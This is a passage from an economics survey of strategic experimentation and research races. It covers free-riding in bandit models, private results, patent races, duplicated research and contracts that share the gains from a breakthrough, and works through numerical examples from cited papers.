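The encouragement effect may be modest even where it exists. In *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, Hörner, Klein and Rady (2022) calculate an example with five researchers and news that is never conclusive. A lone researcher would stop at a belief of 45%, the group in the symmetric Markov equilibrium stops at 40%, and the optimum is to continue to 27%. Encouragement therefore closes a little over a quarter of the gap between the lone researcher's stopping point and the optimum. The five also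 stop working full time once the belief falls below 53%, so research is slow from then on.

### Threatening to stop

All the equilibria described so far are Markov perfect, so researchers don't respond to who did or didn't do the work. Hörner and colleagues drop this restriction and let strategies depend on the whole history.

The best equilibria then rely on the threat that if anyone stops too early, everyone else will stop too. When the belief lies between the cooperative stopping belief and a lone researcher's, the threat is credible because a researcher whose colleagues have all stopped will also want to stop. Taking a break would therefore end the whole group's research, so each researcher weighs the cost of one person's research against the loss of all *N* researchers' results. The same comparison determines the cooperative optimum.

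Hörner and colleagues prove that such threats can bring the group arbitrarily close to the optimum if part of the news arrives as a continuous, noisy signal and researchers can revise their decisions often enough. Just above the stopping belief, the next news is about as likely to be good as bad. Good news raises the belief only slightly, so it usually stays in the range where the group should continue but a lone researcher would not. The others could therefore still carry out the threat, and anyone who stopped early would lose the benefits of continued joint research.

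When successes are conclusive, the threat of punishment cannot deter a researcher from taking a break just before the group reaches the stopping belief, which is when deterrence matters. If nobody succeeds in the next moment, everyone will stop anyway. If somebody does succeed, everyone will know that the project is sound and work on it regardless of the break.

When occasional successes are encouraging but inconclusive, full efficiency is possible only if a success at the cooperative stopping belief raises the belief no higher than the lone stopping belief. If the jump is larger, some punishment is still possible, but not enough to reach the optimum, so research stops at a belief between those two stopping beliefs.

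Even when a success is conclusive, threats help when researchers are more optimistic. As decisions become more frequent, the best equilibrium approaches one in which everyone works full time until the belief falls to *p*₁. Researchers then no longer slow down, but they still stop too early. In the two-person example, this raises the value per researcher from 1.22 to 1.25, compared with 1.27 at the optimum. About 70% of the loss in the symmetric equilibrium therefore comes from working too slowly, and the rest from stopping too early.

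Cooperation is possible in these models but not guaranteed, because the worst equilibrium gives each researcher no more than a lone researcher would get. Hörner and colleagues also note that the equilibria with infinitely many switches have no counterpart when researchers make decisions at fixed intervals, which makes threats a more plausible route to efficiency than ever-shorter turns.

### Keeping results private

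In *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, Heidhues, Rady and Strack (2012) study conclusive successes in a discrete-time model. When results are public, no one does research in any Nash equilibrium once the belief that success is possible falls below the level at which a lone researcher would stop. This holds even in equilibria where players threaten each other. The total number of attempts differs from a lone researcher's by at most one. The version published in 2015 shows that the problem of too little research persists even if a mediator helps the players coordinate.

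Efficiency becomes possible if results are private. Researchers still see whether a colleague is working, but they learn the colleague's results only if the colleague reports them. Reporting takes no effort, and nobody can check the reports. Even so, honesty is easy to sustain, because one researcher's success does not reduce another's reward. Falsely claiming a success would also be self-defeating, since the colleague would believe it, work on the project forever and report nothing further.

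Privacy helps because researchers can delay their reports. Suppose the two researchers in the running example start with a belief of 83% and agree to work full time for eight years before sharing any results. If both fail throughout, their combined evidence would lower the belief to about 17%, where a cooperating pair should stop. But each knows only about their own failures, so each still holds a belief of 50%. At that belief, research yields as much on average as safe work, so neither has a reason to stop early. If results were public, both would have known about all the failures and slowed down years earlier.

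This arrangement requires a high starting belief. Heidhues and colleagues have another that works from any starting belief if the periods are short enough. If one researcher takes an unplanned break, the other concludes that the first has succeeded, and from then on works without reporting anything. The first researcher therefore loses the information they hoped to get without working. But someone who had succeeded would have every reason to keep working, and Heidhues and colleagues concede that the inference may not be fully convincing.

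Renault, Solan and Vieille (2026), in *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs*, remove communication. Two researchers alternate, and each sees the other's choices but never the results. A colleague who keeps working may have succeeded, so the observer stays more optimistic than if failures were public. This also gives an unsuccessful researcher a reason to continue, since continuing may persuade the colleague to keep trying.

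Renault and colleagues prove that researchers make at least as many attempts as they would if results were public. They get sharper bounds only for equilibria in which researchers don't randomise, after excluding beliefs like the one about the unplanned break. If a lone researcher would start the project and it turns out to be worthless, the number of attempts is at least the cooperative number minus two and at most twice the cooperative number, and for some parameter values it comes arbitrarily close to that upper bound. Equilibrium effort can therefore be above or below the cooperative level even without a prize for being first. But equilibria that meet these conditions don't always exist, especially when the researchers are very patient.

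### Projects that cannot both be sound

In the models discussed so far, bad news for one researcher makes all of them more pessimistic. Klein and Rady (2008), in *Negatively Correlated Bandits*, study the opposite case, in which exactly one of two projects is sound. For example, one company may be developing a drug on the hypothesis that a virus causes a disease, while another assumes the cause is a bacterium. Each company is committed to its own hypothesis, and a failure by one makes the other more optimistic.

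If the stakes are low enough, the unique Markov perfect equilibrium is the cooperative optimum. The condition is

*g*/*s* < (2*r* + *λ*) / (*r* + *λ*),

which is equivalent to a lone stopping belief above 50%. With the discount and arrival rates used above, a sound project must pay less than 1.33 times as much as safe work. Suppose it pays 1.25 times as much. A lone company would then work on its project only if the project had at least a 57% chance of being sound.

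The two probabilities add up to 100%, so the companies never both want to do research. If the first company works without success and gives up at 57%, the second company's probability has risen only to 43%, so it still doesn't start. Neither can use the other's failures, so neither can free-ride. A planner would make the same choices, even though the companies may never find out which hypothesis is right.

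With higher stakes there is some free-riding, but the companies always find the answer eventually. They can't both be pessimistic, so at least one keeps working. At intermediate stakes there are many equilibria. With the same discount and arrival rates, at least one of these equilibria is efficient for any given starting belief, as long as a sound project pays no more than about 1.72 times as much as safe work.

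Once a sound project pays at least twice as much as safe work, the equilibrium is again unique, and each company works on its project only when doing so is immediately at least as profitable as safe work. This is because two simultaneous failures offset each other and leave the belief unchanged, so joining a rival who is already working has no informational benefit. If a sound project pays three times as much as safe work, a company joins only when its own project has at least a 33% chance of being sound, whereas the optimum is to join at 27%. This fairly small gap affects how soon the companies find the answer, but not whether they do.

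### Waiting to copy

Firms can also free-ride by waiting for another firm to succeed and then copying it. *Experimentation, Patents, and Innovation* (Acemoglu, Bimpikis and Ozdaglar, 2011) models two firms, each with its own project that succeeds with probability *p*. A firm can try its project at any time, but only once, and the result is public. If it succeeds, the other firm can copy the innovation instead of trying its own project. A firm that is the only user of an innovation earns Π₁ in present value. If both firms use the same innovation, each earns Π₂, which is less than Π₁ but more than *p*Π₁. A firm that sees a success therefore prefers copying it to trying its own project.

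Both firms would rather go second. The one that goes first expects *p*Π₂, because the other will copy any success. The second firm gets the same if the first succeeds, and if the first fails it can still try its own project, which is worth another (1 − *p*)*p*Π₁ in expectation. In the symmetric equilibrium each firm waits for a random length of time and makes its attempt at a rate that leaves the other indifferent. The benefit of waiting must equal the cost of delay, so the attempt rate *a* satisfies

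*a*(1 − *p*)*p*Π₁ = *rp*Π₂.

Suppose that *p* is 0.2, Π₁ is 100, Π₂ is 70 and the discount rate is 0.1. Each firm then makes its attempt at a rate of about 0.09 a year, and nearly six years pass on average before anyone tries. The firms' joint expected profit is 28, compared with 44 if one tried immediately and the other followed without delay.

This order is optimal for the firms when 2Π₂ > (1 + *p*)Π₁, that is, when sharing an innovation doesn't reduce profits too much. The equilibrium then always yields more than half of the optimal joint profit, though the share can be arbitrarily close to half.

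When sharing reduces profits more, both firms should try their own projects at once. If Π₂ is 30, doing so yields 40, but the equilibrium yields 12, which is less than the 20 that a single firm with no rival would expect. In these cases the equilibrium yields a fraction Π₂/Π₁ of the optimum, which can be arbitrarily close to zero if *p* is also small. The shortfall can be much worse than in Keller and colleagues' model, because here the copier also takes some of the innovator's profit. In their model, a researcher working alongside others never does worse than one working alone.

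Acemoglu and colleagues show that a fixed payment from the copier to the innovator, like a compulsory licence fee on a patent, can restore the optimum. With Π₂ at 70, any fee of at least 40 but less than 50 does this. At a fee of 45, a firm that goes first expects 0.2 × (70 + 45) = 23. A firm that follows expects 0.2 × (70 − 45) + 16 = 21, where the 16 comes from trying its own project if the first firm fails. Going first is better than waiting, so there is no delay. Once one firm is making its attempt, the other does better by following than by trying at the same moment, which would yield 20, so one firm goes first and the other follows. With Π₂ at 30, a fee above 10 makes copying unattractive, and both firms try at once.

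A subsidy for research can't guarantee this result. A small subsidy leaves the equilibrium with delay in place, and one large enough to eliminate that equilibrium also allows another in which both firms try at once, when one should wait. The licence fee avoids this problem because a firm collects the fee only if it succeeds and the other firm copies its success.

The right fee depends on the project, however, and whoever sets it must know the chance of success and the profits under both arrangements. The optimum here also includes only the firms' payoffs. Including consumers can change whether the firms should try together or in sequence, since consumers may value a second independent innovation more than a copy of the first.

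Acemoglu and colleagues also consider firms that know their own chances of success but not their rival's. In equilibrium, the firm with the better project goes first, so waiting reveals useful information. In one example, if an innovator keeps at least about 90% of its profit after being copied, the firms do better in the equilibrium with delay than if one of them, chosen at random, tried immediately. Higher licence fees still tend to reduce delay here, but they typically can't achieve the full optimum.

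## Models in which a breakthrough helps or harms the losers

Researchers do too much research in the patent races described earlier, where one firm's success hurts the others, and too little in the bandit models, where it helps them. Many real breakthroughs do both. A firm whose competitor finds a better drug loses customers, but it also learns that such a drug can exist and may be able to sell its own version. Wu models both effects together and finds the point at which they cancel out.

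### The efficiency condition

Wu starts from Keller and colleagues' model, in which safe work pays *s* a year and a full-time researcher on a sound project succeeds at an arrival rate *λ*. In Wu's version, the first breakthrough ends the race. From then on, the winner receives *W* a year and each of the other *N* − 1 researchers receives *L* a year.

These incomes cover everything a researcher earns after the breakthrough, including any remaining income from an old business. They also cover one-off payments, since a lump sum *R* is worth the same as an income of *rR* a year at a discount rate *r*. The group's total income after a breakthrough is *T* = *W* + (*N* − 1)*L*, which Wu assumes is more than the *Ns* it earned before.

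A year of research costs *s* in lost safe income. At a belief *p* that the project is sound, success arrives at rate *λp* and raises the group's income from *Ns* to *T*. The group should give up when the expected gain only just covers the cost:

*s* = *λp*(*T* − *Ns*)/*r*.

The cooperative stopping belief is therefore

*p*ₙ = *rs* / (*λ*(*T* − *Ns*)).

As before, everyone should research full time above this belief and nobody should below it.

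Now take a researcher whose colleagues have all stopped. Success would raise this person's income from *s* to *W*, so carrying on is worthwhile until

*s* = *λp*(*W* − *s*)/*r*.

The two equations differ only in what they count as the gain from success. The group's gain is

*T* − *Ns* = (*W* − *s*) + (*N* − 1)(*L* − *s*),

and the researcher counts only the first part. The second part is the change in the losers' incomes. If losers end up with more than *s*, the researcher undervalues success and stops too early. If they end up with less, the researcher overvalues it and stops too late. Wu proves that the cooperative optimum is a Markov perfect equilibrium if and only if *L* = *s*, and that it is then the only one. Since the two are unlikely to be equal by chance, researchers left to themselves will nearly always get it wrong in one direction or the other.

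The condition doesn't include the winner's income because that income appears in both calculations. If a sponsor adds to the winner's reward without taking anything from the losers, researchers persist for longer, but the group also has more to gain from persisting. The arrival rate and the number of researchers don't affect the condition either, although more researchers widen an existing gap.

Keller and colleagues' model is a special case in which losers go from *s* to the higher income *g*, so research stops too early.

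The condition resembles the one for patent races without learning, where equilibrium effort was optimal if the loser's payoff equalled the value of still being in the race. When researchers are about to give up, being in the race is worth *s*. At more optimistic beliefs it is worth more, so a rival's success hurts a loser who receives only *s*. Each researcher therefore has a stronger incentive to work than the group does. This does not cause excessive effort in Wu's model, because at those beliefs everyone should already be working full time and nobody can do more.

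If researchers could work faster at an increasing cost, as in the patent-race example, they would work too fast early on, and no single payment to losers would be right at every belief. *Efficient Resource Allocation in Discrete-time Breakthrough Bandit Models* (Hu and Zou, 2025) studies a related case, in which extra hours within a period add less and less to the chance of success. A cooperating team then works part time and does less as failures accumulate, but never quite stops. Researchers acting separately free-ride and procrastinate. Hu and Zou restore the optimum with a profit-sharing contract, but its terms have to change from period to period.

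### An example with three ways to divide the gains

Suppose two researchers each earn 1 a year from safe work, the arrival rate is 1 and the discount rate is 0.5. After a breakthrough they have 4 a year to divide, with no lump sum. The breakthrough adds 2 a year to their joint income, which is worth 4 in present value, so they should continue until the belief falls to 1/4.

Under an equal split, both researchers receive 2. Success gains a researcher only 1 a year, worth 2, so each stops when the believed probability that the project is sound falls to 50%. Research is also slow before then, because each would rather wait for the other to do it. At a belief of 80%, each works only 16% of the time. Even if they were certain the project was sound, they would work only half the time.

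Under winner-take-all, the winner receives 4 and the loser nothing. A researcher working alone would continue until the belief fell to 1/6. With a rival, there is a range of equilibria in which both work full time and then stop together at some belief between 1/8 and 1/6. Within that range, a researcher does best to stop if the rival stops. If the rival carries on, stopping means risking one's whole income with no chance of winning, so it is better to continue. Wu compares this to a "fear of missing out". Below 1/8, the fear no longer justifies continuing, because winning instead of losing is worth 8 in present value, and less than an eighth of that doesn't cover the cost of a year's research.

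If the winner receives 3 and the loser 1, the loser earns the same as before. In that case, both researchers work full time until the belief reaches 1/4, then stop.

The table shows the results for a starting belief of 80%, with value again measured as a constant yearly income.

| Division (winner–loser) | Stopping belief | Researcher-years without success before stopping | Chance of missing a sound project | Value per researcher |
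|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all (4–0) | 1/8 to 1/6 | 3.0 to 3.3 | 4% to 5% | 1.36 |
| Equal split (2–2) | 1/2 (approached) | 1.4 | 25% | 1.16 |
| Three to one (3–1) | 1/4 | 2.5 | 8% | 1.37 |

The pair loses very little under winner-take-all here, because the extra research comes only at the end, and only if everything before it has failed. Under the equal split, they lose more than half of the possible gain over safe work. The equal split does better when the project is less promising. At a starting belief of 20%, neither a cooperating pair nor a pair who shared equally would begin. Under winner-take-all both would begin, and each could expect a payoff between 0.96 and 0.99, which is less than they would get if the project didn't exist.

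Among the winner-take-all equilibria, both researchers prefer the one in which they stop earliest, but even then they continue past the optimum. Wu finds that for some parameter values they can stop at the optimal belief by threatening to start again if the belief falls any further. He considers this equilibrium unstable because a little more bad news about the abandoned project would make both researchers resume work on it.

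In this example, "winner-take-all" means that the loser also loses the income from safe work, which could happen if the new product made the old one worthless. If a sponsor instead offers a prize to the winner and the others return to their usual work at their usual pay, then *L* = *s* and the competitors stop at the right time. The 3–1 division is the same as a race in which the loser keeps an old income of 1 and the winner takes everything else.

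### Contracts that close the gap

Researchers who know they face this problem could agree in advance on how to share the gains. Wu gives two simple versions of such an agreement.

The first depends only on who won. After the breakthrough, each researcher receives an income of *s*, and the winner also takes whatever remains. In the example, this turns any division into 3–1. If the law would otherwise give the winner everything, the winner could pay the loser 1 a year, or a single sum of 2, which is worth the same at a discount rate of 0.5.

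Wu imagines a drug regulator arranging such payments, which he calls "participation trophies". The regulator needs to know what the losers would have earned without the new drug, which they have a reason to exaggerate. It doesn't need to know when the research began, how much each firm spent on it or how likely it was to succeed. Losers receive the payment whether or not they worked hard, but this doesn't tempt them to be idle, because it leaves them no better off than if there had been no discovery.

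When a breakthrough helps the losers, they pay the winner instead. Wu's example is a group of people fishing in a lake that may have no fish. Whoever catches the first fish helps the others, so they could each put money into a pot for that person and take it back if nobody catches anything. Wu describes the payment as small, but it can be large. In the two-person example used for Keller and colleagues' model, a colleague's success raises the loser's income from 1 to 2 a year, a gain worth 10 at a discount rate of 0.1. The loser would have to pay the winner all of that gain for the pair to continue until the belief fell to 17%, the cooperative optimum, instead of stopping at 25%.

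The contract also works if researchers can't see how hard the others are working, but they then follow a timetable instead of a shared belief. In the 3–1 example with a starting belief of 80%, both work full time for about fifteen months and then stop. If one suspected the other of slacking, the lack of success would be less discouraging, so that researcher would have more reason to keep working.

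In some collaborations, people cannot tell who made the breakthrough, or would consider it rude to ask. Wu's second contract instead bases each person's share on how hard they were working at the moment of success. In the example, the researchers divide half of the total of 4 equally and the other half in proportion to effort at that moment. If both were working full time, each receives 2. If only one was working, that person receives 3 and the other receives 1.

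This gives the same incentives as the first contract because a researcher who supplies half of the current effort has a half chance of succeeding, so the expected reward is the same. Earlier effort is irrelevant. If everyone does what they should, all receive equal pay, but promising equal pay regardless of effort always leads to too little research in Wu's model. The breakthrough raises total income, so an equal share always leaves the losers better off than before.

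The second contract depends heavily on the assumption that past work does not affect the current chance of success. A mathematician who worked on a proof for ten years but was on holiday when a co-author completed it would receive only the guaranteed part. Wu leaves models with accumulated knowledge to future work.

Both contracts can handle researchers with different amounts of time or staff. A laboratory with twice the staff, and so twice the income from safe work, needs a guarantee twice as large. But the contracts fail when an hour of one researcher's work is more likely to produce the breakthrough than an hour of another's. The group then wants them to stop at different beliefs, as in Das and colleagues' model.

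Suppose that in the 3–1 example one researcher's arrival rate is 0.9 instead of 1. The weaker researcher should stop at a belief of about 43%, and the stronger one should continue alone until 25%. Under the contract, the weaker one continues until about 28%. Between 43% and 28%, a success by the weaker researcher often only replaces one that the stronger researcher would have achieved at a lower cost, but the weaker researcher still receives 3 for it. A smaller reward for winning would make the weaker researcher stop earlier, but it would also make the stronger one stop too soon, so the same reward can't be right for both.

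Differences in ability can distort effort in teams as well as in patent races. Ozerturk and Yildirim (2025), in *Who gets the credit?*, study teams in which one member's work helps the others and the public assigns credit after the team succeeds. More able members receive too much credit and work too hard when these benefits to colleagues are small, but receive too little credit and work too little when the benefits are large. Das and Klein (2020), in *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?*, find that the equilibrium of a patent race matches the firms' joint optimum only if the firms are equally able or there is no patent protection.

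### Competing or cooperating

Firms can run their research jointly instead of writing a contract. *The Impact of Market Structure and Learning* (Besanko and Jianjun Wu, 2013) compares joint research with competition. In its model, firms also choose between a safe investment and risky research, and a discovery may help or harm the firms that didn't make it.

If a discovery helps the other firms, competing firms never invest more than cooperating ones, either at a given moment or in total, and social welfare is no higher under competition. If a discovery harms the other firms, cooperation never raises total investment, and it may lower social welfare.

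A competition authority can be more relaxed about joint research when discoveries spill over to rivals, because cooperation then corrects free-riding and outsiders benefit from the additional research. When discoveries take business from rivals, cooperation cuts research that is excessive for the firms but may be valuable to consumers. A study that combined both kinds of industry might therefore find that joint ventures had little average effect on research, even if they had large effects in opposite directions in the two.

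In the 4–0 example, suppose that a breakthrough is also worth *B* a year to people outside the race, such as consumers. The socially optimal stopping belief is then 1/(2(2 + *B*)), which is 1/6 if *B* is 1 and 1/8 if *B* is 2. An outside benefit somewhere between a quarter and a half of the researchers' own income is therefore enough to justify all the research done under winner-take-all. With that benefit, a merger that moved the stopping belief back to 1/4 would make society worse off.

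The threshold is much lower than in the earlier patent race because more research can determine whether the breakthrough happens at all, as with Ada and Ben.

### Races with two stages

A breakthrough often completes only part of the work. In 1986 Bednorz and Müller reported superconductivity in a ceramic at 35 kelvin, a temperature at which it had seemed impossible. Physicists concluded that other such materials might exist, and hundreds joined the search after another team reported superconductivity at about 90 kelvin. Dosis and Muthoo (2019), in *Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition*, use this case to show that an early success can attract rivals as well as discourage them.

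In one model, two firms must each complete a research stage and then a development stage, and the first to complete both receives a patent. At the start, neither knows whether the product is possible. The first success in the research stage proves that it is and puts the successful firm in the lead. The other firm must then decide whether to continue, now knowing that the product is possible but also that it is a stage behind its rival.

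Suppose a firm working full time gives up 1 per period in other profits and, if the product is possible, has a 10% chance each period of completing its current stage. Nobody discounts the future. The firm that is behind then stays in the race only if the patent is worth more than about 32.7.

If the patent is worth 32, the other firm drops out. The leader can then expect 22, the patent's value minus an average of ten periods' costs. The first stage is worth attempting as long as a 10% chance of 22, multiplied by the belief that the product is possible, covers the cost of 1. This holds down to a belief of 45%, which is also the cooperative stopping belief. The result fits the condition *L* = *s*, because the firm that drops out returns to its other work with its profits intact. However, the firms still spend too much before they stop, because both work at once when, with no discounting, it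 would be cheaper for one to try at a time.

If the patent is worth 34, the other firm stays. The leader then expects only about 18, compared with 24 without competition. Since being first is worth less, the firms give up when their belief falls to 55%, whereas the optimal point for giving up has fallen to 42%. At any belief between 45% and 55%, they would therefore do research for a patent worth 32 but not for one worth 34. A fall in the product's value, for example in a recession, can thus increase research, which is Dosis and Muthoo's most surprising result.

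Dosis and Muthoo attribute the early stopping to free-riding, but this seems to be only part of the explanation. With a patent worth 34, the firm that is behind can expect to gain just 0.3 from the leader's success, so it has little to free-ride on. Most of what the leader loses is the cost of two firms racing through the development stage. If the firms could coordinate their research but not their development, they would still stop at 54%. Free-riding matters more when the patent is more valuable. With a patent worth 60, the firms stop at 26% instead of 20%, and coordinating only the research stage would bring them to 22%. Agreements about early research may therefore achieve little when firms expect a costly contest later.

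Below the same threshold, a firm that completes the research stage wants to announce this at once, because its rival will then quit. Above the threshold, the firm would prefer to keep its success secret. In Dosis and Muthoo's model, firms don't have this choice because each sees the other's results. If they could hide their results, hearing nothing from a rival would no longer mean that the rival had failed.

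## Models of duplicated research

In most of the models so far, researchers learn immediately when a rival succeeds, so nobody keeps looking for what a rival has already found. In practice, results can take years to arrive, and competitors may keep them secret. Researchers then repeat one another's work without knowing it.

### When a second attempt is useful

As with Ada and Ben, a second attempt is worth making if the discovery is valuable enough, because the first may fail. But the second attempt would add nothing if both teams used the same approach and it worked either for both or for neither.

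In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), Nelson considered when the US Air Force should pay for competing designs. He found the case for doing so clearest when the Air Force wants a large technical advance, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system.

The number of simultaneous discoveries is a poor measure of how much research people duplicate. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that historians of science rarely record failures, so the known cases leave out teams that tried the same thing and failed.

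### The two effects of duplication

When a rival may also succeed, a researcher's extra effort is worth less to the group, because a second success adds nothing. It is also worth less to the researcher, who may lose the prize to the rival. If both values fell equally, researchers would reduce their effort by the right amount. The value to the researcher usually falls less, because someone who succeeds at the same time as a rival can still win some or all of the prize.

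Suppose that Ada and Ben can each choose their own chance of success, *x* for her and *y* for him. The prize is 100, and a chance of *x* costs 100*x*². Raising *x* slightly costs 200*x* per unit. It brings the pair 100(1 − *y*) per unit, since Ada's success matters only if Ben fails. If they split the prize after a tie, it brings Ada

100(1 − *y*) + 50*y* = 100(1 − *y*/2).

Without a rival, Ada would choose a 50% chance of success. In equilibrium she and Ben each choose 40%, and the cooperative optimum is 33% each. The risk of a tie therefore reduces each researcher's effort by 10 percentage points, while the cooperative optimum requires a reduction of nearly 17.

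If a tie paid Ada and Ben nothing, each would be discouraged enough to choose 33%. A tie could pay nothing if two firms brought out the same product and competed until neither made a profit. If consumers gain everything the firms lose, 33% is the social optimum.

The order in which results arrive also matters. If Ada's result will come first, she wins the whole prize even if Ben also succeeds. Ben then takes full account of the risk that his work will be redundant, but Ada has no reason to consider how her success would affect him. She chooses 50% and he chooses 25%.

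### Results that arrive late

*Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) cites figures showing that a new drug takes a median of 7.3 years to get from its first human trial to approval. A company that starts a trial today may lose to one that started years ago and has not yet reported results.

In one model, investors arrive one after another, and each can invest once, up to one unit, in a technology that may or may not work. The result arrives after a fixed lag, and the first investor to succeed wins a prize of 1. Everyone can see what earlier investors spent and which of them have already failed, but not the results that are still pending.

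An investor wins only if the technology works, the investment succeeds and no earlier investment succeeds first. If the believed probability that the technology works is *p*, the arrival rate is *λ* and the total of pending investments is *K*, the probability that it works and that none of the pending investments will succeed is

*µ* = *p* × e^(−*λK*).

Investing is worthwhile if *µ* is above (*c*/*λ*)e^(*r*Δ), where *c* is the cost per unit, *r* is the discount rate and Δ is the lag.

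In one of Klein and colleagues' examples, the cost is 0.2, the arrival rate is 0.7, the lag is one period and the discount rate is 0.1% per period. The threshold is then about 29%. If a period is a year and people initially see a 40% chance that the technology works, the first investors put in everything they have. After a little less than six months, so many results are pending that *µ* has fallen to 29%, and investment stops. People still see a 40% chance that the technology works, because no results have arrived.

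The first results arrive after a year. Each failure makes the technology look less promising, but it also removes a competitor. The second effect is stronger, so investment starts again. Each investor puts in the amount invested exactly one year earlier, multiplied by the current estimate of the probability that the technology works. Investment therefore resumes at 40% of its original level, falls to 32% and then stops again, because nobody was investing at that point a year earlier. The same pattern repeats every year, with no investment for about 52% of the time.

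Longer lags make these breaks longer. If people are optimistic enough at the start, there are no breaks, and investment declines gradually after the initial rush. In the example, this requires an initial belief of at least 58%.

Klein and colleagues compare this equilibrium with the choices of a funding agency that pays all the costs and collects the prize. If no investment succeeds, the agency's total investment eventually equals the equilibrium total. At beliefs below 29%, investing is not worthwhile even without competition. At higher beliefs, somebody will invest once enough of the pending results have arrived. Free-riding does not reduce the total because an investor with only one chance cannot wait for others to do the work.

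Equilibrium effort therefore differs from the cooperative optimum only in its timing. In the example, about two-thirds of the total investment occurs before the first result arrives. The agency would invest in waves, cutting back while many results were pending and increasing investment again later.

The loss from bad timing can be large relative to the profit. After the initial rush, investors in equilibrium only break even on average, so the group's entire expected profit of about 0.018 comes from the first six months. If the agency spread the same total investment over thirty equal annual instalments and stopped after a success, it could expect a profit of about 0.026. Waiting reduces the profit very little at a discount rate of 0.1%, and a less patient agency would gain less from spreading out the investment.

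The breaks depend on some of the assumptions. If investors do not know how long the lag is, breaks still occur when it is long enough, but only finitely many times. If each additional unit of investment costs more than the last, investment never stops completely, although it can still rise and fall. If investors can choose when to invest and the lag is long enough, many of them invest at the same moment, once per lag, until they become too pessimistic.

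### Failures that rivals never hear about

In the model with lags, everyone eventually learns about every failure, but real companies often have a reason to hide theirs. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2016) models two firms that each waste time on projects the other has already found fruitless.

Both firms start on a risky project that leads either to a valuable product or to a dead end. A safe project is also available, which is less valuable but certain to work eventually. The first firm to complete either project receives that project's whole value. Successes are public, but neither firm can see which project the other is working on or whether the other has hit a dead end.

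A firm that finds a dead end switches to the safe project without telling its rival. If the rival knew, it would switch too, and the firms would compete for the safe prize. Instead, the rival carries on with a project that cannot succeed.

Secrecy also causes firms to abandon good projects. If a firm has heard nothing from its rival, the rival may still be working, or it may have found a dead end and moved on. Suppose the risky project has an initial probability *µ*₀ of being good, and the rival gets results at rate *λ*. After time *t* without any news, the firm's belief has fallen to

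*µ*₀ / (1 + (1 − *µ*₀)*λt*).

The weaker firm becomes pessimistic faster because its stronger rival should have had a result by now. The weaker firm eventually switches to the safe project even if neither firm has found a dead end. If the firms shared their results, both would stay on the risky project until one of them had an answer.

In a 2013 version of their article, Akcigit and Liu illustrate this with a race to develop a drug that has a one-in-six chance of working. The stronger firm gets a result at a rate of 6.5% a month and the weaker firm at 2.6%. After three years without news, the weaker firm's estimate of the chance that the drug works has dropped from 17% to under 6%, and it gives up. Together, the two firms do an average of 14.9 years of risky research for each successful drug, compared with 11 years if they shared their failures. The average cost is $499 million instead of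 $382 million.

Repeated dead ends account for almost all of the firms' loss in this example. But the calculation leaves out the effects on patients, and Akcigit and Liu note that early switching delays the drug by almost four years.

The firms lose about 12% of their joint payoff even if the safe product would earn only $1 more than its research cost. A firm will hide a dead end to keep a rival from pursuing that $1 profit, although hiding it wastes about $19 million on average. This result depends on firms having no other reason to share, because a small reward for openness would overcome such a weak motive for secrecy.

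Akcigit and Liu describe a scheme that would provide such a reward. A firm that proves it has found a dead end receives a payment from its rival through a mediator. The mediator is necessary because a rival that had already seen the information would have no reason to pay for it. With a dollar at stake, payments of 50 cents to the weaker firm and 20 cents to the stronger one are enough. If the safe product would earn $10 million more than its research cost, the payments rise to $4.7 million and $1.8 million. They do not present the scheme as practical, since whoever ran it would need to know the details of the race. It also works only if firms can prove that they have failed.

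Privacy can improve research when one person's success does not reduce another's reward, as in Heidhues and colleagues' model. In Akcigit and Liu's model, privacy does harm because firms hide their failures, knowing that a rival who learns of one becomes a competitor for the next prize.

### Choosing between an old method and a new one

Duplication can also distort the choice of research method. Das and Klein study two firms seeking the same breakthrough, such as a treatment for Alzheimer's disease. Each can use an established method, which succeeds at a known arrival rate *λ*₀, or an innovative one, which succeeds at a higher rate if it is sound and never succeeds otherwise. Both firms see all choices and results, and neither method has a direct cost.

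The first breakthrough ends the race. The winner receives a share *α* of the prize and the loser receives the rest. Das and Klein interpret *α* as the strength of patent protection, from 1/2 with no protection to 1 under winner-take-all. The formulas here come from their 2020 working paper. The main results are the same in the version published in 2024, but there Das and Klein describe equilibrium efforts as too "clustered" in the innovative method rather than duplicative.

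If the firms are equally able, equilibrium matches the cooperative optimum at every level of patent protection. Suppose both have an arrival rate of *λ*₁ with the innovative method if it is sound, and *λ*₀ with the other method. At a belief *p* that the innovative method is sound, it is currently faster if *pλ*₁ is greater than *λ*₀, so both firms use it until the belief falls to *λ*₀/*λ*₁. Both methods lead to the same prize, so each firm's best way to win is to use the faster one, which is also best for the pair. Besanko and Wu find too much research in a similar race between equal firms because the safe option in their model is a separate project with its own income, which a firm gives up to compete.

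The result changes if one firm is better at using the innovative method. Suppose the established method has an arrival rate of 0.2 a year, a sound innovative method has a rate of 0.5 for the stronger firm and 0.4 for the weaker one, and the discount rate is 0.1. The stronger firm should use the innovative method until the belief that it is sound falls to 40%, and in equilibrium the firm always does.

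For the weaker firm, the two methods are equally fast when the shared belief in the innovative method is 50%, but in the cooperative optimum it switches to the established method earlier, at 65%. Each failure with the innovative method lowers the shared belief, so the stronger firm gives up on that method sooner. The pair does better by leaving more of this work to the stronger firm.

Under winner-take-all, the weaker firm keeps using the innovative method until the belief falls to 46%, although the established method would give it a better immediate chance of success below 50%. The weaker firm's failures with the innovative method discourage the stronger firm from using that method, where the stronger firm has an advantage. This improves the weaker firm's chance of winning. Weaker patents reduce this incentive. With no protection, the firms share the prize equally, and the weaker firm switches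 to the established method at the optimal 65%.

Das and Klein conclude that an intermediate level of protection gives the earliest expected breakthrough. At a winner's share of

*α* = (*r* + *λ*₀) / (*r* + 2*λ*₀),

which is 60% in the example, the weaker firm switches at exactly 50%, when its two methods are equally fast. They argue that weaker protection makes it switch too early and stronger protection makes it switch too late. They suggest that this could help explain why research productivity has sometimes fallen after patent protection became stronger.

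The first half of this argument seems flawed. At any given belief, the chance of success in the next moment is highest if each firm uses the method that is currently faster for it, but this does not minimise the expected wait, because the weaker firm's failures also affect what the stronger firm does later. Research has no direct cost in this model and the two payoffs always add up to the same prize, so the firms' joint payoff depends only on when the breakthrough comes, and the cooperative optimum already favours speed.

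The table gives the expected wait in the example, starting from an 80% belief that the innovative method is sound.

| Winner's share | Belief at which the weaker firm switches | Expected wait in years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no protection) | 65% | 1.940 |
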